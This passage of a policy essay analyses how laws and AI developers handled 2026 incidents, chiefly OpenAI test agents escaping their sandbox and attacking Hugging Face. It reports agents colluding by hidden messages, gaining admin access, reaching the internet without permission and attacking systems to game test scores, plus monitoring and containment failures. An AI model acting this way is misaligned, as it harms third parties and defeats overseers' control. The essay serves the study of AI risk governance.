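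Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model's deception of its developer, which the law treats as evidence. The breach in the running example hurt nobody, so the developer would have to report it only if the AI system had used deception to get out. Even then, the developer would have to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, and wouldn't have to state how close the event came to catastrophe.

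The state can learn of near-misses in other ways. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the company had no incident to report.

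SB 53 lets each developer set its own criteria for choosing a response. A large developer must publish a framework that describes its capability thresholds and anything that triggers an update, review the framework every year, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. The developer could list near-misses as a trigger, but it doesn't have to. Each year, the state's Department of Technology will review only the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. It has no instruction to reconsider how much risk is acceptable. This is consistent with a California State Assembly committee analysis, which described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

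New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. The governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) has the same four kinds of incident and the same 30-day rule for justifying changes as California's law. However, it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they determine that one has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe it has.

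New York's act provides one way for incidents to lead to changes in the law. From 2028, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, including any changes it recommends to the act. The office could propose a limit on acceptable risk, which the legislature could then adopt.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
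|---|---|---|---|
| Incident as evidence | Yes, near-misses can trigger a new assessment | Only for deception by a model | As in California |
| Incident as harm | Yes, companies report serious incidents | Yes, for three of the four kinds | As in California |
| Incident as a reason to revise acceptance criteria | Not named | Left to the developer | Left to the developer, but the state may recommend changes to the law |
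| Explanation of changes | A changelog that says how and why | A public justification within 30 days | As in California |

All three sets of rules require a company to explain a changed threshold, but none requires it to say whether it changed its risk estimate or its risk tolerance. Regulators could ask for this without new science. A changelog entry could give the old and new risk estimates, in words if necessary, the old and new tolerances, and the name of whoever had the authority to change each.

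## How developers and governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training, other developers disclosed incidents of their own, and politicians argued about whether to slow AI development. Hardly anyone said whether they were counting the event as risk already accepted, raising their estimate of the risk, or lowering the risk they would accept. Readers can often tell from the reasons they gave and the conditions they set for resuming work.

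### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, a less powerful model. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected to hacking tests.

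The agents also attacked OpenAI's own research network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a group of computers there. A security alert that day started an investigation, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible for the attack.

Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have joined the attack mainly to find out how the test would score their answers.

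The investigators spent six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, though they say these tools are often unreliable. They didn't examine the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat.

### How close it came to something worse

The attack harmed Hugging Face, so it was a near-miss only for something worse, and commentators had different outcomes in mind. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have had much worse consequences. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is more concerned about the company losing control of its models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's Preparedness Framework, its main set of rules for dangerous models, may define catastrophic risk differently.

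The attack probably had a low chance of ending in mass casualties. The agents were trying to get a better test score, and some refused to take part when they saw what the others were doing. But analysts would be wrong to record the outcome as a full success for OpenAI's safeguards, which deserve little credit for how the attack ended. Activity fell after many agents stopped running early on 12 July, and METR's investigators don't know why they stopped. The alert that led OpenAI to act came a week later.

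The event came closer to a lasting loss of control. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work using the same family of research models. They then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. OpenAI regained control, but it needed more than a week to find everything it wanted to stop. Nobody appears to have published a probability of the breach ending in either outcome.

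### Whose estimate was surprised

Whether the July breach fails the surprise test depends on whose expectations count, because some of OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks:

| Date | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission | The significance didn't reach the leaders who handled the July security incident |
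| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared software service | Staff took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew of |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed the hacking tests |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Metz and Stone also quote this statement in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

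OpenAI hasn't published how often it expected such events, so its estimate can't be tested directly. But suppose that in the spring it had expected one serious containment failure a year. By early July it had seen two in about eight weeks: the unauthorised internet access in May and the takeover of the shared service in June. At a rate of one a year, the chance of two or more in eight weeks is about 1%, so the estimate would have failed the surprise test before the attack on Hugging Face.

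Both failures involved the same service, so one could argue that they should count as a single failure. In that case, staff had found a path that agents could use repeatedly, and they needed good evidence that they had closed it before resuming the tests.

Senior managers were surprised. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company did not monitor the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected." An engineer who had watched agents reach the internet in May had less reason to be surprised when they did it again in July.

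The scale of the attack was harder to foresee. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "an absolutely wild incident". The staff who raised concerns in May had evidence that agents could get out and pass messages to each other, but that doesn't mean they could have predicted 700 agents working together on an attack.

The missed warnings are also a reason to re-estimate how often a warning fails to reach somebody who will act on it. Suppose analysts had assumed that this step fails one time in ten, and had given that figure the weight of ten past cases. If it failed in both May and June, the estimate rises to 3/12, or 25%. Any path to catastrophe on which staff are the last safeguard is then two and a half times as likely as the analysts thought, and better test environments would not change that.

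### A dangerous AI system or a badly built test

Some critics think the event revealed little about AI. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it "a major security operational failure rather than an AI capability result". Horatau, a security engineer, argues that OpenAI built the test environment as if nothing hostile would run inside it. Security engineers have struggled with such environments for more than thirty years. They now assume that attackers will eventually get out, so they add further defences and monitoring to limit the damage. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in AI safety engineering, and the journalist Eoin Higgins also attribute the event to a poorly restricted test and reject the view that OpenAI lost control of its AI.

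OpenAI's findings partly support the critics. The company admits that its monitors did not run on these tests. It later found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. Staff were able to stop the agents once they decided to, so the critics have a case against the phrase "loss of control" if it means that nobody could have intervened.

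However, the agents would have attempted the same things in a better test environment, even though the results would have been different. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computer system had become more frequent as training went on, as had the more serious kinds of unauthorised message between agents. The training had rewarded some of this behaviour. METR's investigators also found that some agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

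The hazard rate depends on how often AI systems try to escape the test environment and how often it fails to contain them. Horatau's argument is about the containment failures, and OpenAI's findings about training are about the escape attempts. Either is a reason to raise the estimated hazard rate for the tests OpenAI was running in July.

The two explanations have different implications for other developers. If the test environment explains everything, OpenAI can return to its old risk estimate once engineers have rebuilt that environment, and companies with well-designed tests have no reason to change their own estimates. If the training produced models that look for ways out, any developer that trains models similarly should raise its estimate. The behaviour wasn't confined to one model. On 19 July, a different unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's next major model, Astra,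 also gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems, although it used material that the earlier agents had left behind.

Incidents at other companies are weaker evidence than they seem. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic's and Meta's models also hacked real systems during tests, but that these incidents all arose from work by one security firm, Irregular. Several models may have shared a tendency to attack systems outside their task, or Irregular may have set up its tests in a way that allowed such attacks.

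### "Warning shot" and "outlier scenario"

OpenAI published two descriptions of the breach on the same day in August. In its summary, it called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. In the technical report, it described "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events" in which tasks were impossible, models kept working for a long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goal.

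A near-miss is a reason to raise the risk estimate if it is a warning shot, but it might not be if it is an outlier, since any estimate above zero allows for occasional bad luck. In that case, a developer could argue that the amount it routinely counts against its risk allowance for exposure already covered the breach.

The facts fit the first description better. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in the hacking test, which were impossible or nearly so. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving messages for each other since May. All three conditions were common in OpenAI's own tests, so it isn't surprising that they eventually occurred together. If OpenAI didn't expect the combination, its estimate was faulty.

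Common Dreams reported that Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also called the incident "a quintessential warning shot". He presented it as evidence that catastrophic risk is real and argued for regulating the most powerful models. His argument rests on a higher risk estimate and doesn't require the public to accept less risk than before.

### OpenAI's pauses in training

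On 18 August, OpenAI explained its first pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the incident, it had stopped its most advanced models from doing research in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then let this work resume piece by piece. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results) on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold.

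The company gave two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face, and preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Before the breach, the framework already required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of such a model during its development. Stricter controls on Astra therefore followed from an existing rule, which OpenAI could have applied without changing the risk it accepts. Outsiders can't tell how much of the two weeks was due to each reason.

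Under the reversal test, the longer hold rested on the risk estimate, because new evidence would end it. OpenAI said it would proceed with its largest run after smaller experiments had given it more evidence that its models behaved as intended and that its safeguards worked. But it didn't say how good the results had to be. When it restarted the run on 28 August, as it later reported in *Path to Astra*, readers had no published standard to check the decision against.

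OpenAI had already acted in a similar way before it knew that its models had attacked Hugging Face. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes OpenAI's limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company paused access and used the failures to design better tests. This is the simplest form of re-estimation, because the failures exposed a gap in how the company measured risk and it changed the measurement.

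In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within the scope of its authority. This decision is harder to classify, because OpenAI may have applied its old standard to a model that failed it, or it may have adopted a stricter standard after July. Outsiders could tell the difference if a company published its pass mark before testing.

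### The Preparedness Framework and safety cases

OpenAI also announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates to December 2023, according to Constantin. It wanted the new version to cover training as well as release, and to reflect the environments in which future models will work. The main danger in July came from a research model that the company never intended to release, so covering training corrects a risk model that gave too little attention to harm from unreleased models. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't say whether "sufficiently minimize" would mean a lower probability of catastrophe than before.

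In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, saying that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity's risks are acceptable. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

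By November, every OpenAI research job in which a model acts as an agent needed a link to an approved safety case, according to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Somebody therefore has to justify running such a job. Previously, a job could run unless somebody found a reason to stop it, as on 27 June, when on-call staff saw no need to.

A company could start requiring proof of safety without lowering the risk it accepts, even though the requirement will stop some jobs that used to run. It might do so because it has become less sure of its estimates, much as an engineer adds a margin for unforeseen dangers. The effect depends on what reviewers require before they approve a safety case. If they have no figure for acceptable risk, two reviewers could approve cases under very different limits.

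### What the replayed monitoring shows

OpenAI now uses newer monitoring software that examines a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating or unauthorised access. After the breach, the company concluded that this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

A day would probably have been enough. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. By contrast, Metz and Stone report that the agents carried out much of the intrusion within 13 hours.

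The result is better evidence about detection than about whether anyone would have stopped the agents. Staff received an alert on 27 June, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. The replay may also overstate how well the new system would catch a different attack, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour.

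OpenAI's comparison of its models with and without their usual safeguards suggests how much risk analysts can miss if they treat tests like ordinary use. Suppose a developer's models are 100 times as likely to break into something during a hacking test as in ordinary use, and these tests make up 1% of their activity. The tests would then account for about half of the total risk. An analyst who applied the ordinary rate to all activity would miss nearly all of the risk from tests.

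OpenAI called some of these measurements preliminary and made them with the same hacking test. They also concern break-ins, few of which would lead to a catastrophe. But they are rare published measurements of how much the danger varies between two kinds of exposure.

### The second escape, in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training took advantage of a configuration error and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, from the Russian news outlet The Insider.

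OpenAI's work on containment after the July escape did not prevent a second one within about ten weeks, but its monitoring improved. In July, eleven days passed between the agents reaching the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. In September, a monitor caught the model within minutes, although the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. Those times come from California's lawsuit against OpenAI, and no court has tested them.

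In November, OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction from a person or a monitoring system. If the lawsuit's account of September is accurate, most of the delay came before the instruction to stop, so the new system will help most where OpenAI lets monitoring systems stop a job without waiting for a person.

On 18 November, OpenAI set out the safeguards it uses from research to public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to IT之家's summary, OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had shown that it cannot rely on sandboxing (isolating a model in a restricted environment) alone to contain highly capable models. The company has since rebuilt its research systems with several layers of isolation.

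This is the clearest case of re-estimation among OpenAI's responses. The company named the evidence, the assumption it undermined, and the resulting change, but didn't publish how often it now expects a sandbox to fail. Extra layers provide the full reduction in risk implied by their individual failure rates only if they fail independently. A configuration error that affects several layers at once would remove much of the benefit.

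### Anthropic's incidents and its changed risk rating

Anthropic announced in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In August, the company said it had stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These steps don't show whether it had changed its risk estimate or its tolerance for risk.

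The company's risk ratings look like more direct evidence that it raised its risk estimate. In July, its system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety document published with the model) rated the risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, as "very low". In September, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 rated the same kind of risk one step higher, as "low".

But the two ratings describe different models. A more capable model can deserve a worse rating even if Anthropic's earlier judgement was correct. The change counts as re-estimation only if Anthropic made it because of evidence that its July rating had been too favourable. In that case, Anthropic should also revise the rating for Opus 5, because evidence against a rating method applies to every model rated with it.

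Ratings in words also can't show how much the risk changed. "Low" might mean twice the probability of "very low" or a hundred times as much. No developer, including Anthropic and OpenAI, appears to have published a figure for how much risk its past work has used up. None of the responses of 2026 therefore strictly counted an incident against a risk allowance. A developer may have privately regarded a breach as part of the risk it had accepted, but it had no published total to subtract that risk from.

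### Calls to slow down, and Trump's refusal

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

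Supporting the three proposals does not necessarily mean accepting less risk. None of them sets a limit on the probability of catastrophe, and someone who has always accepted the same amount of risk could support them after concluding that AI is advancing faster than its safeguards. OpenAI gave this kind of reason in August, when it wrote that its ability to understand, align and secure its models "must stay ahead" of their capabilities.

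Slowing down reduces the total risk only if developers use the extra time to make each model safer. Releasing 100 models, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, carries a 63% total risk whether the releases take ten years or twenty. If developers use the delay to halve the risk of each model, the total falls to about 39%. Supporters of a slower pace therefore need to explain what developers will do with the time. Outside evaluators are part of an answer, because they might find weaknesses that the developers missed.

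President Trump refused to slow AI development. In late September, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, and CBS News quoted him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He may think that the risk is small, that the benefits justify a large one, or that other countries would go ahead anyway. Another breach might change the mind of someone who holds the first view, since they disagree with Amodei about facts, but it might not sway someone who holds the second, even if they accepted Amodei's estimate of the danger. Asking Trump about a fixed probability of catastrophe would help to show which view he holds, as it would with the public.

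The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, could improve risk estimates. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. OpenAI cited it in November when it gave four organisations access to its models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

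Altman had promised in September that such evaluators would have "employee-like access". Researchers interviewed for Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the programme falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on an approved list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

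These restrictions matter because the warnings in May and June came from OpenAI's own staff. An evaluator who could talk freely to engineers would be more likely to hear a similar warning than one who examines only models and test results.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. The complaint describes the attack on Hugging Face as part of a pattern. According to IBTimes UK, it alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. The figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks, and OpenAI has yet to answer the claims at trial.

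If the numbers are right, an estimate of the rate of these incidents based on public reports would have been about a third of the true figure. Event accounting would have been off by the same proportion, unless the unreported incidents were less serious. The gap would also weaken OpenAI's description of the July breach as an outlier, since an event that looks exceptional among 27 incidents may look less so among 80. Outsiders would need to know how far each unreported incident got before something stopped it to judge whether the breach was an outlier.

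Bonta mainly treats the incidents as harm and misconduct, so his case doesn't depend on any particular estimate of catastrophic risk. He is seeking penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe up to $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size.

He also wants an injunction and an order requiring OpenAI to abate the alleged nuisance, and these could affect the company far more. To write such an order, a judge might have to decide which safeguards are good enough for tests like the one in July. California's law on frontier AI would be little help, because it doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.
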